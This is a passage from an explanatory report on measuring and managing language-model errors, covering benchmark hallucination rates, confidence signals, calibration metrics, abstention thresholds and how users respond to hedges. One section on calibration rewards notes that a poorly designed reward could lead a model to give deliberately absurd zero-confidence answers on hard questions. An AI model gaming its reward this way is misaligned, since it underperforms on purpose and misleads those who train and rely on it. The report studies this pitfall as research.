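An update can also invalidate the result. Programmers who fix one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. To be confident that reliability has not fallen, engineers have to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Similarly, when a vendor replaces the language model behind a product, the buyer has to start counting flawless cases from zero again, unless there is good reason to think that the new model is at least as reliable on the same work.

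Test cases that share a cause of error provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If an office tests a system on 3,000 benefit applications that are near-copies of ten basic situations, the system may get all the copies of a situation right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 26%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent trials without an error.

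Wrong reference answers can make a system's measured error rate too high or too low. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to err on 2% of the cases, and a system that repeats those mistakes but makes no others will appear perfect. Adding cases doesn't help, because the share of wrong reference answers stays the same. To confirm an error rate of one in 10,000, a buyer needs an answer key with an even lower error rate, or has to investigate every case where the system and the key disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

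### Error rates of current models

The newest language models have error rates far above the range in which these limits matter, at least on hard questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions in six areas, including health and law. Models answer its 3,000 questions without tools such as web search, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

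The company's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in the table are approximate calculations.

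| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partial answer | 10% | 37% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, share of definite answers | 24% | 7% |

The 69% means that when Claude Fable 5.1 lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Its error rate across all questions is about a third of that figure. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains much more often, so it makes far fewer errors but also answers fewer questions. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a system is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer, however many those are. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

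Models have improved quickly on this test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. At the time, only three models had a net score above zero, and the highest was 4.8. The current edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so comparing scores across the two editions understates the progress.

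None of these figures predicts the error rate in a particular office. The questions are deliberately hard, and a product that can search a database of judgments or medical guidelines may do much better. The answer key may also contain errors, since the company used a language model to write the previous edition's questions from academic and industry sources.

Artificial Analysis also runs tests that are closer to professional work, though neither of the following two yields a plain error rate:

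- **Law:** Harvey LAB-AA has 120 tasks, such as drafting a memo from case documents. A task earns no credit if the result contains a material hallucination, but it can also lose credit for missing other requirements.
- **Medicine:** MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long medical records. An answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record, so an omission and a false statement both count as failures.

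Both tests are also small. By the rule of three, even if a model made no errors, its true error rate could be as high as 2.5% on the legal tasks and 5% on the medical questions. The company asks a model each medical question three times, but repeating a question shows little about how the model would handle a new patient's record. For medical advice, Wu and colleagues' figures on the potential for severe harm are closer to what a clinic needs to know, but they date from 2025 and don't cover the newest models.

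### Comparing AI with the professionals it assists

Since testing can't confirm an error rate of zero, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a social and political decision that technical evidence can inform but not settle. One possible standard is the error rate of the professionals who do the work now. Patients and benefit claimants already bear the consequences of human errors, and rejecting an AI system that would reduce those errors leaves them worse off. In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that because human surgeons often fail, even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk, and it might operate where no surgeon could.

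This standard is also much easier to test. Suppose clerks make errors in 5% of decisions on their own and 3% with an AI assistant. A trial with about 1,500 decisions in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fair comparison, both groups need similar cases, and the graders shouldn't know which decisions involved AI. The office also has to measure its clerks' errors, because a general belief that people make mistakes doesn't provide a figure for comparison.

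A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because AI systems can make different kinds of errors from people. A supervisor may know that tired clerks transpose digits, but not think to check whether a diagnosis in an AI system's fluent summary appears in the notes. Suppose clerks err in 4% of cases and supervisors catch three-quarters of those errors, leaving 1%. If an AI system errs in 2% of cases but supervisors catch a quarter of its errors, 1.5% remain. The comparison should therefore cover the errors left after the usual checks, and count the most harmful kinds separately.

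AI systems can also repeat the same error across many patients. Different doctors have different weaknesses, so a patient whom one doctor misdiagnoses may get the right diagnosis from another. If both doctors rely on the same model, the second opinion may only repeat the first. If the model's errors fall mostly on patients with one rare condition, its average error rate won't show this, even if it is lower than the doctors'. A vendor can correct a repeated error for all users at once, whereas doctors have to unlearn a bad habit one by one, but someone has to test the correction.

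Responsibility for an error can also be less clear when an AI system is involved. A patient harmed by a doctor's error usually knows whose decision it was, but if the doctor relied on an AI system, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor can each blame another, as Omnilert and the school officials each defended their own part in the Kenwood case. This matters to the people harmed by the remaining errors, though it is no reason to doubt a measured reduction in errors. An organisation can address part of the problem before using a system by agreeing with the vendor on who will investigate errors, who will correct them and who will pay compensation.

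## How systems estimate their confidence and when they should decline to answer

A test gives one error rate for a whole system. Knowing that a system is wrong in 5% of benefit decisions doesn't help a caseworker find the wrong ones. To find them, the caseworker needs a confidence signal for each answer. The four main sources of this signal are token probabilities, confidence that the model states in words, agreement among repeated answers, and probes of the model's internal activations. Conformal prediction can use any of these signals to set a cut-off with a statistical guarantee.

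### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence signal multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a finished answer:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's T tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.65. Length alone shrinks the product, so engineers often take its Tth root, which here gives 0.87.

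Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway, but vendors of commercial models often withhold them. The typical problem with this estimate is that it measures the probability of a particular wording rather than of the fact it states. If a model splits its probability equally between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", neither answer can score above 50%, although both are right and mean the same thing.

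A variant, P(True), gets round this by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true or false. Software subtracts the model's raw score for the word "False" from its raw score for "True" to get a number z, and converts z into a probability:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This requires one extra short run of the model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, then corrected the result using 500 questions with known answers. They replaced z with αz + β and fitted α and β to the record of right and wrong answers. As long as α is positive, this recalibration changes the probabilities but not their order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

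### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The easiest method is to ask the chatbot to give, along with its answer, a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is right. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot, including those whose vendors hide the token probabilities.

However, the number is itself generated text, and models tend to state numbers that are too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* suggests one possible reason, that the model may imitate the way people express certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the number changes with the phrasing of the prompt. It also depends on both the information a model holds about its own uncertainty and its ability to put that information into words, so a model could have good information and still express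 it badly.

The confidence levels that systems state also tend to cluster. If nearly every answer comes with a stated confidence of 95% or more, no cut-off can separate the good answers from the bad ones. Hedges such as "probably" carry even less information, though they are what most users see.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In agreement methods, the system answers the question several times, and the share of answers that agree serves as a confidence signal. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the computation needed to compare them.

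Comparing the wording alone would count "two years" and "24 months" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning, usually with the help of a language model, and then measuring how widely they spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p_g · ln p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. Suppose a lawyer asks ten times how long a client has to bring a claim. Six answers are "two years", two are "24 months" and two are "three years". Sorted by wording, they form three groups with an entropy of 0.95. Sorted by meaning, they form two groups, of eight and two answers, and the entropy falls to 0.50. If all ten meant the same, it would be zero.

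This method measures only variation, so it misses consistent mistakes. If the true limit is one year but the training data repeated an outdated limit of two years many times, the model may answer "two years" all ten times. The entropy is then zero, which indicates maximum confidence, and asking a hundred times would not help. Checking for agreement works best for catching answers that the model makes up afresh each time, such as the three different titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation.

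Asking models from several companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a single-author industry study, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions about an invented folder of financial documents. The models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs. Sánchez audited the automatic grading and found that it had rejected some correct answers. Under a provisional regrading the correlation fell to 0.21, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the failures were correlated under both gradings.

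Agreement methods can also raise false alarms. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty caused by a gap in the model's knowledge and uncertainty caused by the question. If a user asks for "the limit" without naming the country, several answers may be right, and the system should ask which country the user means.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. These are the large sets of numbers the model calculates between receiving a question and answering it. To build a probe, engineers run the model on questions they have already labelled, for example as answerable or unanswerable, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict the label. Running a finished probe takes little compute, but building one requires labelled questions and access to the model's internals. A hospital that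 rents a commercial model therefore depends on the vendor to build one.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before each model wrote its first token, the researchers compared its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91, but on average it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

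They traced this to a small share of the models' components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier trained on these components' activations was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the original score difference at deciding whether to answer, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models therefore contained information for a better decision that their output didn't fully use.

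A probe can detect only what was labelled in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs to recognise unanswerable questions, so it may not flag a model's wrong answer to an answerable one. Their results carried over to other question sets and to somewhat larger models, but an office can't assume that a probe trained on encyclopaedia questions will work on patient records.

### Conformal prediction

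The four signals above come without any guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by comparing each new case with past cases whose answers are known. In its standard form, it returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a clinic wants a list of diagnoses that contains the right one at least 90% of the time:

1. The clinic collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses and runs the system on each.
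2. It gives each case a score, which is one minus the probability that the system assigned to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the system did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For n cases and a permitted error rate α, the rule is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the cut-off.

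The guarantee is

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

It relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument works for any model and any confidence signal, though a poor signal makes the lists longer.

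A similar argument works for abstention. With n past questions, an office can choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the number of wrong answers released plus one is at most α(n + 1). With 999 past questions and an α of 5%, the system may release at most 49 wrong answers on them. The chance that it gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%.

Terven and colleagues point out that this guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of released answers that are wrong. If the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the 5% limit. Because the limit applies to an average, the error rate can also be much higher in a small group of patients.

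Exchangeability can fail in the same ways as the assumptions behind the rule of three, for example after a model update. The office then has to collect new cases and reset the cut-off.

### Measuring how good a confidence signal is

To judge a signal, a tester needs only two facts about each answer: the confidence and whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

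ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap for each answer:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, depends only on the order of the confidence values, and higher is better.

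The table applies all three measures to the imaginary systems A, B and C from the start of the report. These systems gave the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but with different confidence values.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.366 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.324 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For system B, each of the four right answers at 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the Brier sum, and the wrong one adds 0.64. The two right answers at 40% add 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.16 each. The total is 2.00, or 0.20 per answer. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, which count as half each, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

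The choice of bins affects ECE. System C's ECE is 0.366 with separate bins for its wrong answers (at 90% confidence) and its right ones (at 99%). With a single bin from 90% to 100%, it is 0.354, because underconfidence on the right answers offsets some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. The difference can be larger with real data.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a system for stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the system states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. But the score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. B scores better than A although both are perfectly calibrated. C scores worst although it discriminates perfectly, and recalibration could make it the best of the three.

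None of these measures counts hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and still have a calibration error of zero. A tester should therefore report accuracy alongside these measures.

### How post-training changes calibration

Pretrained models usually have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, but the further training that turns them into assistants tends to worsen their calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, training on example conversations and training on human ratings can both have this effect, even when accuracy improves.

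Training on problems with checkable answers can have the same effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct answers. On a separate set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and one measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This is probably because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error the same as a hesitant one. Training keeps raising the probability of whatever earned a reward, and nothing in the reward lowers the model's confidence.

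Because of this damage, many researchers turned to stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which trained assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still prone to overconfidence. The paper also reports that these assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. This is a problem for methods such as P(True), in which a model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct.

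### Measurements on recent models

Vendors give buyers little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

Independent tests show large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score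 of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

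A test on logical proofs gave less reassuring results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the three lowest. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had an error of 0.27. If a system declines to answer below a confidence cut-off, the errors at the highest confidence level matter most. At that level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

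Sánchez's study tests newer models on tasks closer to office work. In one condition, each model received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other, it had to search the full folder. Each model attempted the 41 questions three times.

| Answers with a stated confidence of 90–100 | Number | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
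| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in the top range for every answer, so its ratings were almost useless for finding its errors. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated at the top. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full folder had a confidence of 80 or more. Under the provisional regrading, this share fell to about half. The exact figures are uncertain, but under either grading, a policy of accepting any answer with a confidence of 80 or more would have accepted many wrong answers.

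### When answering is worth the risk

Even a perfect confidence signal doesn't determine when a system should answer. That depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if

p > t = L / (1 + L)

The confidence a system needs before answering depends on L, the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. When L is 1, the system should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and to 90% when L is 9. For example, an office that saves $20 with each correct draft and loses $180 with each wrong one has an L of 9.

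The formula includes no penalty for abstaining, although a patient who gets no advice may be harmed and referring a question to a human expert takes the expert's time. If abstaining carries a penalty of a points, the threshold falls to (L − a)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and a = 1, for example, the system should answer when its confidence exceeds 50%, instead of 75%.

Now suppose a system answers ten questions with these confidence values: 97% (right), 95% (right), 92% (right), 88% (wrong), 85% (right), 78% (right), 70% (wrong), 62% (right), 55% (wrong) and 40% (wrong). Applying the thresholds gives these results:

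| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 3 | 90% | 33% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 2 | −6 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 | −30 |

Risk here means the share of the given answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. If the confidence signal is useful, risk falls as coverage falls because the system first withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, whereas a useless signal leaves the curve roughly flat because right and wrong answers are withheld at the same rate. A buyer can use the curve to find how much coverage remains at an acceptable risk, or to compare two products at the same coverage.

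The threshold works as intended only if the confidence values are well calibrated. With L = 9, a 90% cut-off would have let GPT-5.6 Sol give all 123 of its answers in Sánchez's easier condition. Because 82.9% of them were right, it would have scored about −0.71 per question, much worse than abstaining every time. An office that had measured the model's accuracy in that confidence range would have known to reject the answers.

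### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know", and even that test might give this response fewer points than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and to advertise their models, so a method that reduces errors through abstention can appear to make a model worse.

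Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from early 2026. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers in the table are approximate because they are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
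|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other three models', but all four lost accuracy. Most of the remaining errors were cases where the model gave matching wrong answers twice, which a check for agreement can't catch.

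Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an "open rubric". They told the models that abstaining would earn a credit of t, which is equivalent to a penalty of L for errors. Models generally abstained more as t rose. With L = 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two, and their scores rose by one or two points. A developer would therefore have a reason to adopt the safeguard at every penalty tested when models are told the scoring rule.

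Telling the models the stakes changed their behaviour, but at L = 3 and L = 9 all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

The experiment used default settings, short factual questions and a language model as the grader. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A company that builds a legal or medical product could state one for them, but it would first have to decide how serious a wrong answer would be.

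### What a single threshold leaves out

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a threshold ignores how a model distributes the rest of its probability. For example, two models might each give 40% to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The first spreads 59% over wrong options and leaves 1% for "I don't know", while the second gives 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". A threshold based only on the 40% treats the two models alike.

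Burns proposes a score that separates them:

DCS = (p_c − P_W) · (1 − p_idk)

where p_c is the probability of the right answer, P_W is the total probability of the wrong ones, and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. When Burns adapted 12 existing tests to this score, all six models he tried had negative scores on half of them.

The objection matters most when a system picks its answer at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The first model would then give a wrong answer 59% of the time and the second 21%. If the models always output their most probable answer, both are right and the user sees no difference. Computing the score also requires a probability for every possible answer, which is easy to get for multiple-choice questions but not for a legal memo.

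### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the cost of misplaced confidence into training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model outputs an answer and a confidence q. A typical reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p and the model states exactly that, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore earns most by giving its likeliest answer and an honest confidence.

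Small changes to the formula can encourage a model to give up on hard questions. If a right answer earned only half a point, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. In those cases, the model would do better by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of pattern in practice. With poorly designed rewards, models lost accuracy mainly on the harder questions.

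Another obstacle is that models' stated confidence initially clusters around a few values, and rewards can't reinforce values that a model never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes adding a training stage before reward-based training. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a target confidence based on whether it was right and what share of all the answers were right. With this added stage, five reward methods achieved better calibration and discrimination without losing accuracy.

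Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate "selector" to check its answers. Both started from Qwen3-14B, an open model. Training the model to abstain, with rewards based on a stated threshold, produced no consistent gain. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict which answers were right. The system then released an answer only if the selector's recalibrated probability was above the threshold.

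On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, the selector's coverage averaged 30.9% over thresholds of 65% and 85%, compared with 20.2% for recalibrated P(True). The average share of released answers that were wrong was also lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%. The first approach failed, but the training runs were small, so it might still work with more data.

On NQ-Open, a different collection, the selector still did better than P(True) but scored below a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had recalibrated the selector only on TriviaQA questions. Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, so switching between them is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to court filings or patient records.

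## How people act on an AI system's stated uncertainty

A selector withholds doubtful answers. Many products instead show the answer with a signal of doubt, such as a percentage, a hedge or a disclaimer, and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Even a well-calibrated signal prevents harm only if it leads users to make better decisions.

### Trust, acceptance and correct decisions

Experiments on stated uncertainty measure trust, acceptance and correct decisions, and a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Acceptance is the behaviour of adopting the system's answer. A decision is correct if the user's final answer is right, whether or not it came from the system.

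Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. If a is the share of the system's answers that are right, then

share of correct decisions = a · A + (1 − a) · R

where A is the share of right answers that users accept, and R is the share of wrong answers that they replace with the right one. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer is enough. With more options, the user also has to find the right one.

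The formula shows why a hospital can't judge a system by how often doctors override its recommendations. Suppose a diagnostic system gives the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. The doctors wrongly override 4 of the right recommendations and correct 7 of the 10 wrong ones, so they make 11 overrides and 7 errors. After the vendor adds a confidence display, they override only 1 right recommendation but correct only 2 wrong ones. Overrides fall from 11 to 3, but errors rise from 7 to 9. With other numbers, errors could fall along with overrides. To find out whether errors rose or fell, the hospital has to establish the true diagnosis, including for patients whose doctors accepted the recommendation.

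Higher trust is even weaker evidence about errors, because people can trust a bad system. Some researchers therefore compare trust with the system's performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma risk score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction.

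Participants first received one of five introductions to the system. Only one reliably affected how closely their trust in each assessment matched the system's performance. That introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. The match didn't improve as participants gained experience with the system, perhaps because they never learned which assessments were right. They also barely distinguished between trusting an assessment and estimating its accuracy. Since they made no medical decisions, the experiment can't show whether the introduction would prevent errors.

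### The gap between what models and users know

A language model's internal probabilities can contain a useful warning that the user never sees. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost. They tested 301 people in the United States with answers from three early models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

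Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities but hid it from the participants. They chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

The participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. The participants' estimates were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap), with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about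 a topic were no better at judging the answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants gave lower estimates when the model expressed more doubt, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words.

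Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which it already did, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer with low internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so nobody had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Newer models also write differently and make fewer errors, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today.

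Models sound surer than their probabilities warrant, possibly because people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed explanations, which trains the model to write them. Another possible reason is that a model that has already given an answer then produces whatever text best fits it, much as people find more reasons for a choice after making it.

### When knowing which answers to doubt is not enough

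Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't improve their own. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Rejecting a model's advice only helps users who have a better source of answers, and these participants didn't have one.

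*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw the AI's confidence scores. As intended, the scores made participants more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because participants also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

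A confidence signal is of limited use to a member of the public with a medical question. A specialist who sees a low score can examine the patient again or order a test. Someone at home may only be able to look for another source or see a doctor, and the signal is useful only if it prompts them to do so.

People can also reject too many right answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 people solved visual puzzles after seeing an AI system's answer and its probability for each option. The system was right 60% of the time. The participants accepted 75.8% of its right answers and replaced 37.5% of its wrong ones with the right one. By the formula above, they made 0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 60.5%, of their decisions correctly, about the same as if they had always accepted the system's answer.

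The researchers then applied a rule to the same responses. The rule used the system's answer when the system's most probable option was far enough ahead of its second, and the participant's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy to 69.5%, mainly because the rule accepted 95% of the system's correct answers. The confidence signal therefore contained information that the participants had not used. But the researchers calculated this result afterwards from a small group, and the rule needs testing on new people and puzzles.

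### Hedges

A hedge is a phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but", that tells the user an answer may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in an experiment with 404 people. The participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could look up anything they liked. Most participants also had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half of the time. In two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a randomly chosen half of its answers.

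When a search engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), people were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it. These people also answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because they accepted fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

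It may seem odd that randomly placed hedges could help, since they contained no information about which answers were wrong. A likely explanation is that they prompted people to rely more on other sources. The search engine's low accuracy also made doubt cheap. Suppose that a hedge lowers acceptance of right answers by x percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by y. On yes-or-no questions, the share of correct decisions rises only if

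(1 − a) · y > a · x

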